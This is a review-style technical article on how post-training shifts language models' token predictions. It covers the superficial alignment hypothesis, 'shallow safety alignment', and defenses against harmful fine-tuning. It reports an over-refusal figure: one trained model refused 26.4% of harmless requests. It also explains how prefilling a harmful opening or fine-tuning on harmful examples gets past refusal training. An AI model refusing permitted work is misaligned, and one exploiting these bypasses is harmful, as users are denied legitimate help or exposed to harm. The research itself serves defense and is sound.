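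The two models' predictions also became more alike later in the response. Averaged over the 1,000 answers, KL divergence fell with position, while the base model's probability for the token in the answer rose to nearly 1 by the end. That token's average rank under the base model dropped below 5 after about five tokens. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) reports a similar trend for an instruction-tuned model and its base, using the simpler test of whether their top tokens match.

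However, Lin and colleagues gave the two models different prompts. According to their appendix, Llama-2-Chat received its official chat template and a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) that told it to be helpful, respectful, honest and safe. The base model received a plain template with the headings "Query" and "Answer" and no such instructions. Some of the shift at words like "Thank", "sorry" and "cannot" could therefore come from the system prompt rather than from the weights. This probably inflates the share of shifted tokens, mainly at the polite and cautious words that support the claim about style.

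### From shifted tokens to a prompt that replaces tuning

The words that answer the question are mostly at unshifted positions, so Lin and colleagues concluded that the base model already has the knowledge and tuning mainly teaches it to write like an assistant.

If this is right, a base model should give good answers without further training, as long as its prompt supplies the style. Lin and colleagues tested this with a prompting method called URIAL (Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context Alignment). The prompt combines system instructions adapted from Llama-2-Chat's with three worked examples, 1,011 tokens in all, and stays the same for every question. In the examples, the assistant greets the user, gives details (in a numbered list where one is useful), and ends with a summary or an offer of more help. In one, the assistant declines to help the user torture a friend who stole money, but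 offers sympathy and other advice.

GPT-4 scored the answers to the ordinary requests from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT scored the answers to the harmful requests on safety.

| Model | Helpfulness | Factuality | Safety | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, plain template | 3.05 | 3.14 | 1.57 | 2.90 |
| Llama-2-7B, URIAL | 4.22 | 4.16 | 4.29 | 4.33 |
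| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 4.10 | 4.26 | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B, URIAL | 4.57 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 4.63 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 4.36 | 4.29 | 4.75 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B, plain template | 3.70 | 3.78 | 1.50 | 3.33 |
| Llama-2-70B, URIAL | 4.72 | 4.65 | 4.96 | 4.74 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 4.50 | 4.54 | 5.00 | 4.67 |

With URIAL, the two stronger base models scored slightly higher than their official chat versions. People who compared answers to 100 of the prompts mostly saw no difference. For Mistral, they called 71.1% of pairs a tie, preferred URIAL in 20.0% and preferred the tuned model in 8.9%. The style of the examples seems to matter more than their relevance. Llama-2-7B averaged 3.18 with a fixed set of plainly written examples, 3.72 with examples retrieved for their similarity to each question, and 4.33 with URIAL. But URIAL also adds a system prompt, so the restyled examples may not account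 for all of the improvement.

URIAL is better evidence of what the base model knows than the token count is, because the base model writes the whole answer instead of continuing one that the chat model started. With URIAL, Llama-2-7B's factuality score rose by a full point, although the prompt contained no facts about most of the questions.

The scores are weaker evidence that the answers are equally good. Several of the six criteria reward the qualities that URIAL's examples demonstrate, and a language-model judge can mistake style for substance. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on the 1,000 LIMA examples and another on 1,000 grade-school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. GPT-4o then compared their answers to the GSM8K test problems, using the judging prompt from LIMA. It preferred the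 LIMA-trained model on 84.4% of problems and the mathematics-trained model on 0.24%, yet the LIMA-trained model solved only 14.7% of the problems, while the other solved 46.5%. Lin and colleagues score factuality separately, and they accept that coding, mathematics and interactive agents may still need tuning.

### Why the list of shifted tokens can mislead

A list of the most frequent shifted tokens will favor style words even if most shifts involve content. Suppose 1,000 answers each contain ten shifted positions, with four falling on words from the same set of 20 style words and six on words specific to the question. Each style word then appears about 200 times, while few content words appear more than a handful of times. The list would consist entirely of style words, although content accounts for 60% of the shifts. Lin and colleagues list frequent tokens and show examples, but they don't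 report what share of the shifted positions style words occupy.

Connecting words are also easy to replace. A writer could use "However" instead of "But", or start a new sentence, so almost any disturbance, even a small one, can change which option is most likely. Consistent with this, *Nudging* (2024) finds that base and chat models disagree more often where the base model is less certain. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) measures how the likelihood of tokens in reasoning text changes when the prompt changes. The largest changes are mostly in words such as "But", "So", "Let", "Therefore" and "Maybe", and many of the same words appear among both the largest increases and the largest decreases. Tokens that encode problem-specific calculations are much more stable.

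One would expect connecting words to make up a high proportion of the shifted tokens after many kinds of change, including a change of system prompt. To show that chat tuning affects style in particular, a study would need a baseline, such as the shifts that a new prompt causes in the same model.

A word's type also does not indicate how much the rest of the response depends on it. "Cannot" may be counted as a stylistic token, but it can turn an answer into a refusal. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from mathematics, a problem asking for the total cost of 3 dozen donuts at \$68 per dozen, 2 dozen cupcakes at \$80 per dozen and 6 dozen cheesecakes at \$55 per dozen. Llama-2 writes a heading, adds the three prices without multiplying, and answers \$203. Llama-2-Chat begins with "To find the total cost",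 multiplies each price by its quantity, and correctly answers \$694.

Chen and colleagues list 15 places in the chat model's answer where the base model's top token was different. At the first, the base model would have started a heading where the chat model wrote "To". Most of the others also concern wording or layout. But in the total, the chat model wrote "6" where the base model's top token was "8", which would have made the answer \$894. A count by type of word would record many stylistic shifts and very few shifts in content, but it would not show that the stylistic opening led to a correct method or that the changed digit made the result correct.

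Ranks also don't show how much probabilities change. Lin and colleagues give an example from an answer about who created Superman. After "two American comic book", the base model gives "writers" 58% and "artists" 13%. The chat model gives "artists" 48% and "writers" 45%, so it writes "artists". The position counts as marginal because "artists" ranks third for the base model, even though the probability of "artists" more than tripled.

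Small changes at unshifted positions can also add up. Suppose the base model gives every token of a 200-token answer a probability of 0.95, and tuning raises each to 0.99. All 200 positions are unshifted, but with random sampling the base model will produce this exact answer about once in 28,500 attempts, and the post-trained model about once in 7.5. This difference matters to anyone who samples from the model, though greedy decoding would remove it.

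As in the lobster example, agreement on factual words also depends on the prefix the chat model wrote. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that an opening such as "Thank you for asking! The" can be enough to trigger the knowledge. Their URIAL results support that suggestion for ordinary chat questions.

One of their examples suggests that tuning can also change which facts a model states. When asked whether Facebook had changed its name, Mistral-7B with URIAL correctly answered that the company is now called Meta, while Mistral-7B-Instruct said it had not. They attribute the mistake to forgetting during SFT. This is a single case, and the two models had different prompts.

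### Shifted tokens after other kinds of training

If chat tuning shifts style words because of what it teaches, training on a specialist subject should shift different words. In *ADEPT*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025) provide a test using continued pretraining, which is further training of a base model on text from one field. They trained models on medicine and on mathematics, then applied Lin and colleagues' three classes to answers on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam that includes medical and scientific subjects.

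ADEPT compares ordinary continued pretraining, which updates every weight, with its own method, also called ADEPT. The method copies the few layers that matter least for general performance and trains only the copies. After ADEPT training on medicine, 2.18% of positions were shifted, and the prominent shifted tokens were words like "prescription", "diagnosis", "diabetes" and "tumor". After training on mathematics, 1.24% were shifted, with "theorem", "equation" and "quantum" among the prominent tokens. Subject vocabulary, and not only style, can therefore dominate the shifted positions.

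Ordinary continued pretraining on the same medical text, by contrast, shifted 5.61% of positions, and the top tokens included an end-of-turn marker, "CIF", "Registered" and "median", with no clear focus on medicine. Training on a subject therefore does not guarantee that its terms will be among the top tokens.

*ADEPT*'s word clouds also favor specialist words, because they size each token by its base rank divided by its rank after training, not by how often it shifted. A rare medical term that rises from 400th place to first gets a ratio of 400, while a connecting word that rises from fifth to first gets only 5. Lin and colleagues' frequency list favors common words, so the contrast between "However" in one study and "diagnosis" in the other comes partly from how the results are presented. Presentation can't explain all of the contrast, though, since ordinary continued pretraining showed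 no medical focus under the same measure.

Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) repeated the count on more recent models in *The Imitation Game*. They turned the recorded steps of working programs into written solutions to reasoning problems, and used these solutions for both SFT and reinforcement learning. Their "base models", Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, had already been post-trained, so they had probably learned an assistant's style before the comparison began.

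SFT shifted 5.5% of positions, with prominent tokens including "requested", "allowed", "sequence", "algorithm" and "grid". Reinforcement learning shifted only 0.2%, with tokens such as "count", "sum" and "determined". The paper interprets the SFT tokens largely as the surface style of the training text, and the reinforcement learning tokens as part of the reasoning. This division is open to question, because "sequence" and "grid" could easily be part of a solution's content, and "determined" could be a matter of phrasing.

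An earlier study, *Science Out of Its Ivory Tower* (2024), used reinforcement learning to make scientific writing more accessible and compared the resulting models with the SFT model they started from. In one group of models, 1.0 to 1.4% of positions were shifted. The table lists these counts.

| Training | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat tuning, Llama-2-7B | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% | Lin and colleagues |
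| SFT on reasoning solutions | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% | *The Imitation Game* |
| Ordinary continued pretraining, medicine | 75.6% | 18.8% | 5.6% | *ADEPT* |
| Ordinary continued pretraining, mathematics | 85.5% | 10.2% | 4.4% | *ADEPT* |
| ADEPT training, medicine | 88.8% | 9.0% | 2.2% | *ADEPT* |
| ADEPT training, mathematics | 91.5% | 7.3% | 1.2% | *ADEPT* |
| Reinforcement learning for accessible writing | about 89–91% | 8.0–10.1% | 1.0–1.4% | *Science Out of Its Ivory Tower* |
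| Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% | *The Imitation Game* |

The studies used different models and replayed different text, so small differences between rows mean little. But chat tuning, SFT on reasoning solutions and continued pretraining on medicine all left about three quarters of positions unshifted and shifted roughly 5 to 8%. A low shifted share therefore can't show that a model learned only style, because the medical training also produced one and was meant to add knowledge.

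### Later tests of the superficial alignment hypothesis

Later studies have tested the hypothesis without relying on lists of words, and each defines "superficial" differently. For Chen and colleagues, a change is superficial if a model can make it in its output layer alone. They froze all the other layers of Llama-2 and trained an adjustment $\Delta W$ to the output matrix $W$, so that the logits became

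$$\hat{\ell}=(W+\Delta W)\,h$$

where $h$ is the base model's final vector at a position. Training minimized the KL divergence from Llama-2-Chat's next-token distribution to the adjusted model's. The adjusted model can therefore learn to prefer different tokens, but it has to choose them using information that the base model's earlier layers have already computed.

This was enough to reproduce the chat model's safety scores. On a set of harmful requests, the attack success rate of the 7B model fell from 66% to zero, the same as the chat model's. It was not enough for mathematics:

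| GSM8K accuracy | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.7% | 6.6% |
| Base model with URIAL | 4.9% | 17.7% |
| Base model fine-tuned on LIMA | 5.8% | 11.4% |
| Base model with new output layer | 14.0% | 22.6% |
| Chat model | 23.0% | 32.4% |

The new output layer recovered a little over half of the chat model's gain. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, it recovered nearly all of the gain for the 7B model and two thirds for the 13B. URIAL scored high on chat prompts but barely helped the 7B model with mathematics.

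On the bakery problem, the adjusted model began with "To find the total cost", like the chat model, and set up all three multiplications correctly. It then added the products incorrectly and got \$894, the mistake that the base model's predicted "8" would have caused.

Chen and colleagues also measured KL divergence by position on 100 test examples. The base and chat models differed most in roughly the first ten tokens, in line with Lin and colleagues' curve. The new output layer nearly eliminated the divergence at these positions but was less successful with the smaller divergence later in the response. This result complicates using a falling curve as evidence that tuning is superficial, because the curve's height indicates how far the predictions moved, not how much computation the change required.

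Raghavendra and colleagues tested whether a few examples are enough for fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step questions. Performance $P$ rose with the number of examples $D$ approximately as $P\propto D^{1/b}$, where $b$ is a fitted constant, rather than leveling off after the first few hundred. They also used GPT-4o to classify the errors in wrong answers to the mathematics and multi-step questions. Formatting errors mostly stopped falling after 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors continued to fall. The hypothesis that a few examples are enough therefore seems to describe formatting well but reasoning poorly.

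Vergara-Browne and colleagues argue that continued improvement does not count against the hypothesis. Their version concerns the length of the shortest program that adapts a model to a task, and under it a very high score may require a lot of information even if a good score requires little. They compressed prompts, training examples and small sets of added weights, and measured how many bits each needed to reach a given score. Olmo 3 32B reached 72.2% on GSM8K with a program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes), whereas the base models they tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without adaptation. A program of about 151 kilobytes raised the score to 78.4%, and much longer ones added little.

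They also object to Chen and colleagues' definition. Retraining only the output layer of Olmo 3 7B produced a long program with poor accuracy on GSM8K, and they see no reason to call knowledge superficial only if the output layer can read it directly. Both studies can be right about their own measures, because a short prompt can change the computation in every layer by making a model work through a problem step by step. A new output layer has millions of adjustable weights but can't correct a sum that earlier layers got wrong.

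The program lengths are only upper bounds, since a shorter program may exist, and they leave out the effort of finding the program. A prompt that took thousands of trials to find counts the same as one of the same length that worked the first time.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured what post-training adds by comparing public checkpoints of Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 from before and after it. Before post-training, Olmo 3 7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score. Afterwards, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference to the score. The researchers conclude that post-training makes abilities from pretraining much easier to reach.

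SmolLM3 fits this account less well. Before post-training, its best GSM8K score was 58.4%, and its performance leveled off only with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the model's weights. The post-trained version scored 82.8%, which none of the methods tested could get from the base model. Part of that gain may come from training on similar problems, because the post-training data for both models included GSM8K's training problems.

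## Safety training and the first tokens of a response

Shifted tokens such as "sorry" and "cannot" can turn an answer into a refusal, and they usually come at the very start of a reply to a harmful request. Comparing predictions by position is a fairly direct way to measure how much of safety training consists of these early shifts.

### Divergence on harmful answers

Qi and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B-Chat and an instruction-tuned Gemma-7B with their base models. They paired each of the 330 harmful instructions in the HEx-PHI benchmark with one fixed harmful answer and ran the answers through each chat model and its base. In both families, the average KL divergence from chat model to base model was much higher at the first few tokens than later. Lin and colleagues' curve for ordinary chat answers also falls. But on harmful answers that neither model wrote, low later values suggest a weakness,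 because the chat model's predictions are close to the base model's even partway through a harmful answer.

Qi and colleagues use the term "shallow safety alignment" for safety training that changes the base model's predictions mainly at the first few response tokens, just enough to produce a basic refusal. A model trained this way has little to stop it from completing a harmful answer once the answer has begun.

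Each chat model's refusals also begin in almost the same way. On HEx-PHI, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and the tuned Gemma opened with "I am unable" in 96.7%. Qi and colleagues tested the effect of such an opening alone by placing one at the start of the base models' responses and letting the base models write the rest. They used GPT-4 to judge whether the completed responses were harmful.

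| Opening given to the base model | Harmful responses, Llama-2-7B | Harmful responses, Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Without a refusal prefix, the chat version of Llama-2 gave no harmful responses and the tuned Gemma gave 2.1%, so a prefix of a few words brought the base models close to the same level. Pretraining text contains plenty of refusals, and people who write "I apologize, but I cannot" rarely go on to do what they have just refused. "I apologize" alone makes a refusal less certain, since an apology can also come before an answer.

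This test shows that an opening is enough to make a base model look safe, but not that the chat models refuse only because of their openings. The score also counts a rambling but harmless response as a success. The KL curve is the evidence that safety training left the chat models' later predictions mostly unchanged.

### Why training might stop at the opening

The probability of a harmful answer $h$ to a prompt $q$ is a product, so one small factor is enough to make it small:

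$$p(h\mid q)=p(h_1\mid q)\;p(h_{>1}\mid q,h_1)$$

Here $h_1$ is the answer's first token and $h_{>1}$ is everything after it. Qi and colleagues consider the extreme case in which training sets the first factor to zero and leaves the second at one. The model then never gives the harmful answer on its own, but it would complete the answer with certainty if given the first token.

Neither of the usual training methods does much to correct this. People don't naturally write SFT examples that start to give harmful instructions and then refuse. In RLHF, once the model opens nearly every reply to a harmful request with a refusal, it rarely produces the openings that would be penalized. If a harmful opening has a probability of one in 10,000, a run that samples 10,000 replies will include about one.

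The KL penalty in RLHF is another reason to expect a small change. Training can remove harmful responses while staying close to the base model by keeping only the harmless responses that the base model already gives, like the assistant-style answers in the earlier example. If the base model gives harmless responses to a prompt 31.4% of the time, the average for Llama-2-7B above, the KL divergence for the whole response is only about 1.16 nats. The objective does not constrain how the model would continue a harmful beginning that it no longer writes.

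### Two explanations from gradients

Later papers look for the cause in gradient descent itself. The gradient for each training example gives the direction and size of the weight change that would reduce the loss fastest. Every response token contributes part of that gradient.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, argue that the later tokens of a refusal contribute very little to the learning signal. Once a response begins "I cannot fulfill", the base model can already predict much of the rest, and a token it predicts with near certainty has almost no loss left to reduce. Only the opening, to which the base model assigns low probability, produces a strong signal.

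Their proof covers SFT and DPO. It assumes that after some position $t_c$, the base model gives every next token a probability above $1-\epsilon$, in refusals and harmful answers alike. Let $A_t$ be the matrix that says how much each token's probability changes when each logit changes. Under the assumption, its squared size satisfies

$$\|A_t\|_F^2<2\epsilon$$

When $\epsilon$ is tiny, even a sizable change in the logits barely affects the probabilities, so the predictions after $t_c$ stay close to the base model's. The proof also requires the step size to shrink as the number of training steps grows. This keeps the total distance the weights move under a fixed limit, so the result has little bearing on long training runs.

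The assumption of near certainty is stronger than the data support. Lyu and colleagues measured the base model's probability for the next token in a refusal and a harmful answer to each of 256 harmful instructions. For Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the average rose sharply after the first positions but leveled off at around 0.5. They call this a "soft" version of their assumption and note that 0.5 is high for ordinary language, which usually allows many wordings.

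At 0.5, however, the bound is uninformative. The squared size of $A_t$ cannot exceed 1/4 for any distribution, so $2\epsilon$ restricts it only when $\epsilon$ is below 1/8 and the next token has a probability above 0.875. An average of 0.5 may well combine many near-certain tokens with others that are hard to predict, so the bound could hold at some late positions, but the proof requires it at all of them.

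A weaker form of the argument still holds. In SFT, the gradient on the correct token's logit has size $1-p$, where $p$ is that token's current probability. This is 0.95 for an opening token with a probability of 0.05, and 0.5 for a later token with a probability of 0.5. The later token still gets about half as much signal, and a refusal has far more later tokens than early ones (one refusal from Llama-2-7B-Chat is 325 tokens long). Repetition may offset the greater number of later tokens. If nearly all refusals in the training data start with the same few words, the changes from the opening tokens add up across examples, while the changes from later tokens vary and partly cancel.

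Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, argue that safety training changes predictions of early tokens most because of their position. In their account, later tokens depend on longer contexts, which dilutes the gradient as it passes through attention, while early tokens influence all later predictions and so receive gradient from many parts of the loss. On harmful prompts, they found that the KL divergence from the aligned model to the base model fell from about 1.8 at early tokens to about 0.5 at later ones for Llama 3.1 8B.

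This account fits a transformer poorly. Every prediction passes through the same number of layers whatever its position, and SFT weights every token's loss equally. Later losses do send gradient back through the model's processing of earlier tokens, but that gradient trains the model to use those tokens for later predictions. It need not change what the model predicts at the earlier positions.

Bach and colleagues also count "base-favored" tokens, those with a higher probability under the base model than under the aligned one, and treat them as signs of unfinished training. They found more of these on harmful prompts than on harmless ones (45 against 30 at the first positions, 35 against 25 later), and most were punctuation and formatting. But each model's probabilities add up to one, so when training raises the probability of some tokens, it must lower the probability of others, which then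 count as base-favored. The count therefore reflects what training changed at least as much as what it left unfinished. The analysis also compares base Llama-3.1-8B with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so part of the difference may come from the change of version.

Late positions in a response may receive weak gradients because of where they are, or only when the base model already assigns the text high probability. Training on refusals that begin halfway through a harmful answer can separate these explanations, because the base model gives such refusals very low probability. A model should learn them poorly if position is the cause, and easily if the base model's predictions are. Qi and colleagues trained a model on such examples, and it learned them from a few hundred.

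Diffusion language models also provide evidence against position as the cause. They start with a response made of blanks and fill it in over several steps, not necessarily from left to right. *A2D* (2025) adapts the KL measurement to two aligned versions of LLaDA, a diffusion language model. KL was high at the earliest steps and fell quickly, whatever order the model used to fill in the tokens, so the decline followed how much of the response was already filled in rather than distance from its start.

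Part of the decline may not come from training. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-0.6B with a "teacher", a copy of the same model with safety instructions added to its prompt. On responses that the model without those instructions had written to 500 harmful requests, the KL divergence between the two peaked within the first ten tokens and decayed after position 30. Both had the same weights, so training updates cannot explain this curve. Here too, the text already written may have made the two sets of predictions more similar. The comparison covers only one small model, but a falling curve alone is weak evidence about how safety training works.

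### Two tests of the diagnosis

Qi and colleagues measured the divergence curve and also changed the training. If shallow training is the problem, teaching the model to refuse partway through a response should increase the divergence at later tokens and make the model harder to misuse.

They built 256 training examples, each with a harmful instruction, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, the model trained on the refusal as usual. The other half of the time, the refusal came after the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer, with $k$ drawn uniformly from 1 to 100. The resulting text is incoherent, so such examples don't appear in ordinary data. To preserve the model's other behavior, they also included harmless instructions paired with the original model's answers. They had to start from the finished Llama-2-7B-Chat because its original training pipeline is not public.

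KL divergence from the retrained model to the base model rose considerably at the later tokens of harmful answers. The rate of harmful outputs also fell in every jailbreak test. In the test most like the new training data, it fell from between 42% and 57% to under 5%. In a less similar test, it fell from 36.5% to 18.4% on one benchmark and from 65.6% to 19.0% on another. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

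A control by Lyu and colleagues makes it unlikely that more safety data of any kind would have had the same effect. When they trained the same chat model on additional refusals without harmful beginnings, the rate of harmful outputs in a comparable test stayed between 75% and 84%, compared with 4% to 21% when harmful beginnings were included.

The other test runs in the opposite direction. Fine-tuning on harmful examples quickly undoes safety training, and Qi and colleagues found the largest losses, gradients and changes in prediction at the first few tokens. They therefore modified SFT to resist change there. Let $r_t$ be the fine-tuned model's probability for the training token at position $t$ divided by the original chat model's. The modified loss multiplies the ordinary gradient at that position by

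$$w_t=\frac{2}{1+r_t^{\,\beta_t}}$$

At the start of training, $r_t=1$, so $w_t=1$ and the loss is the same as in ordinary SFT. The weight falls as the token becomes more probable than it was originally, and it falls faster when $\beta_t$ is larger. $\beta_t$ is 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four, and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token is ten times as probable as it was originally, its weight is 0.48 at the first position, 0.02 at positions two to five, and 0.89 after that, so training nearly stops at positions two to five and slows only slightly at later ones.

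The table gives the share of harmful responses to HEx-PHI. Llama-2-7B-Chat started at 1.5%.

| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary SFT | Constrained SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| Dialogue summaries (SAMSum) | 23.4% | 3.2% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% |
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 3.3% | 2.0% |

For Gemma, the constraint reduced the rate after harmful fine-tuning from 81.6% to 1.9%. The loss in performance on the new task was usually small, though Llama-2's GSM8K accuracy was 37.4% with the constraint and 41.7% without it.

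Protecting the first five tokens preserved refusal even though the others were free to change. That could not have happened if refusal depended on predictions throughout the response, so the result is good evidence that the opening controls whether these models refuse. It does not show whether the later predictions stayed safe, because a model that opens with a refusal does not use them.

Qi and colleagues' constraint may not reliably preserve safety when the fine-tuning data is harmless. *LookAhead Tuning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on SAMSum and tested it on HEx-PHI. After ordinary SFT, 69.1% of responses were safe, compared with 69.7% under the constraint, whereas the original study had found a large gain. Different training settings may explain the discrepancy. The LookAhead method adds the first words of the answer, or a neutral sentence such as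 "Let's solve this problem", to the training prompt, so the model has less to learn about how to begin. With the neutral sentence, 96.7% of responses were safe. KL from the original model on harmful answers was also clearly lower than with the other methods at the first four tokens, and similar at the next four. This supports the link between early change and lost safety, even though Qi and colleagues' constraint did poorly in this test.

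### Safety training for reasoning models

All of these chat models start answering immediately, so their first tokens have to determine whether they refuse or comply. Because a reasoning model writes an analysis first, this can be determined much later in its output.

In *SAVeR2*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained reasoning models to address safety in their reasoning. The models first imitated 100 examples that assess the request, justify a judgment, refuse, and suggest a safe alternative. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for assessing the risk in their reasoning, keeping both reasoning and answer free of malicious content, making the two agree, and giving a useful answer. KL divergence from the trained model to the earlier one stayed high across positions on safety data, instead of fading after the first few, but was low throughout on general data.

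This comparison uses the reasoning model before safety training as the earlier model, rather than a pretrained base model. The curve therefore isolates the effect of safety training better than Qi and colleagues' curve, which also includes the effects of all the other training that made Llama-2 a chat model. But sustained divergence doesn't necessarily mean sustained safety, because a model that has learned to write a structured risk assessment will differ from one that hasn't at many tokens, some of which are just part of the format.

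Behavioral results better support the claim that the change goes deep. One benchmark grades the reasoning and the final answer separately. For a 7-billion-parameter model, ordinary reinforcement learning with a single safety reward produced safe answers 98.8% of the time but raised the reasoning score only from 24.6% to 27.3%. Training with the four rewards produced equally safe answers and a reasoning score of 77.9%. Training that rewards only the overall result seems to leave the reasoning largely unchanged, much as earlier training did with the later part of a harmful answer.

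Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShallowDefend*, accept that a short span will decide the response and choose what goes in it. Their model writes a brief assessment of the user's intent, then the label COMPLY or REFUSE, then its reply. In one version, reinforcement learning rewards only a correct label in the final turn and the presence of a reply after it. The training's effect, measured by KL per token, was concentrated in this short deliberation. When they forced the label to be REFUSE, the reply was safe in every case, even before the reinforcement learning. Base Llama-2 behaved similarly when its response opened with a refusal.

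Qwen3-8B's average share of safe responses across five sets of multi-turn conversations rose from 46.1% to 71.8% with the new format alone and to 93.4% after training. After training, the model also refused 26.4% of the requests in one harmless set, up from 7.2% originally. The result suggests that concentrated change is not a fault when the tokens that change express a judgment about the request rather than only a habitual opening.

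### Positions or particular words

High divergence at the start of a response could come from the position or from the words that tend to appear there. Phrases like "Sure" and "I apologize" appear mostly at the start, so the two effects are hard to separate.

Fu and colleagues tried to separate the effect of position from the effect of particular words, using the safety-prompted teacher. They took the ten tokens in the model's responses with the highest KL and split each one's KL into a baseline for its position and an excess specific to the token. For example, if KL averages 2 nats at the positions where "Sure" occurs but 5 nats where the model writes "Sure", the baseline is 2 nats and the excess is 3. For the ten tokens, the excess was larger than the baseline. These tokens included the openers "Here", "Sure" and "Certainly", but also the word "Title" and the asterisks that mark bold text.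 Because Fu and colleagues picked the tokens for their high KL, the large excess is partly a result of the selection, and the split does not show what share of all divergence comes from particular words.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EOPSA*, looked at every position with high KL. They too compared a reasoning model with a copy of itself that had safety instructions in its prompt, using responses the model generated without the instructions. About 8% of tokens accounted for 80% of the KL, and they classified each of these positions by the two versions' top tokens. They counted a change from "The" to "But" as a turn toward refusal, a change from "make" to "check" as a move toward considering the risk, and words such as "illegal" as explicit mentions of harm. The neutral category covered punctuation, function words, task-related substitutions, and positions where both versions had the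 same top token.

Safety-relevant tokens made up 29.0% of these candidate tokens and accounted for 48.3% of their KL, so on average each had about 2.3 times the KL of a neutral token. They were only about 2.3% of all tokens in the responses but accounted for nearly 39% of the total KL. The only difference between the two versions was a safety instruction, yet more than half of the candidates' KL came from tokens with no clear connection to safety.

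The classification depends on a word list that a language model compiled, and a function word can matter more than it appears to, but training offers a check. When Liu, Sun and colleagues trained the model to match its prompted copy only at safety-relevant tokens, about 2% of the total, it became safer and kept more of its reasoning ability than when it trained on every token. They also limited this training to the early part of each response, because the prompted copy became much less able to steer a response back to safety as the preceding text grew longer.

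Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, return to a comparison with a pretrained base model. They replayed Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's responses to harmful questions through it and its base, then averaged each vocabulary token's change in probability over all positions. The ten largest gains went to "I", "'m", a comma, "or", "Such", "provide", "can", "cannot", "but" and "assistant". The studies in this section therefore use three different reference points:

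| Study | The trained or prompted model is compared with | Replayed text | Where the differences lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Pretrained base model | Fixed harmful answers | Mainly the first few tokens |
| Wang and colleagues | Pretrained base model | The instruct model's responses | Largest gains on common refusal words |
| Sun and colleagues | Reasoning model before safety training | Safety and general data | Sustained on safety data, low on general data |
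| Fu and colleagues | Same model without safety instructions | That model's responses to harmful requests | Peak in the first ten tokens, and on certain words |
| *EOPSA* | Same model without safety instructions | That model's responses | About 8% of tokens carry 80% of KL |

To test whether these words matter, Wang and colleagues took the 50 words with the largest gains and changed their logits in the base model at every step. Adding 5 to each logit, which multiplies a token's odds against the rest of the vocabulary by about 148, cut harmful responses from 33.5% to 0.5%. Doing the same to 50 random tokens left the rate at 35.0%. Blocking the 50 words entirely raised the harmful rate only to 41.5%.

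The drop to 0.5% is not surprising, because a model pushed this hard toward "I" and "cannot" at every step will produce something like a refusal to almost any request. Removing the words is the better test of whether safe responses depend on them, and most of the base model's safe responses remained safe. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model cannot effectively refuse in other words. An increase of eight percentage points supports a weaker claim, that these words help and that the base model often has another way to avoid a harmful answer. They ran this test on the base model, though, and the instruct model may rely on the words more because training shaped its refusals.

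## Reinforcement learning for reasoning and the positions it changes

The first few words of a reply can determine whether a chat model refuses. But solving a competition problem takes hundreds or thousands of tokens, and a mistake at almost any of them can make the answer wrong. Because RLVR rewards the whole attempt, one might expect it to change predictions throughout the response.

*Sparse but Critical* tests this on Qwen2.5-32B, a base model, and two RLVR-trained versions of it. Both versions come from forms of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes a group of responses to the same problem and training compares their rewards. Response $i$, with reward $R_i$, receives the advantage

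$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

and every token in the response shares it. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct and the rewards are 1 and 0, each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. A positive advantage raises a token's probability and a negative one lowers it.

SimpleRL applies GRPO with fairly tight limits on how far training can change the model. DAPO removes the KL penalty and loosens another of the limits. On the 2024 AIME problems, with 32 responses per problem, the base model was correct 8.2% of the time, the SimpleRL version 25.5% and the DAPO version 44.8%.

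### Most predictions barely change

On the trained models' own responses, JS divergence from the base model was near zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. DAPO changed more positions and gained about twice as much accuracy as SimpleRL, but the two models were also trained on different data, so the extra changes may not all come from the method.

DAPO has no KL penalty, so the penalty can't be what keeps most of the trained model's predictions close to the base model's. The Qwen team found similar sparsity in two other models, Mistral-Small-24B after SimpleRL training and Qwen3-8B after a fairly long DAPO run. They also found it on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

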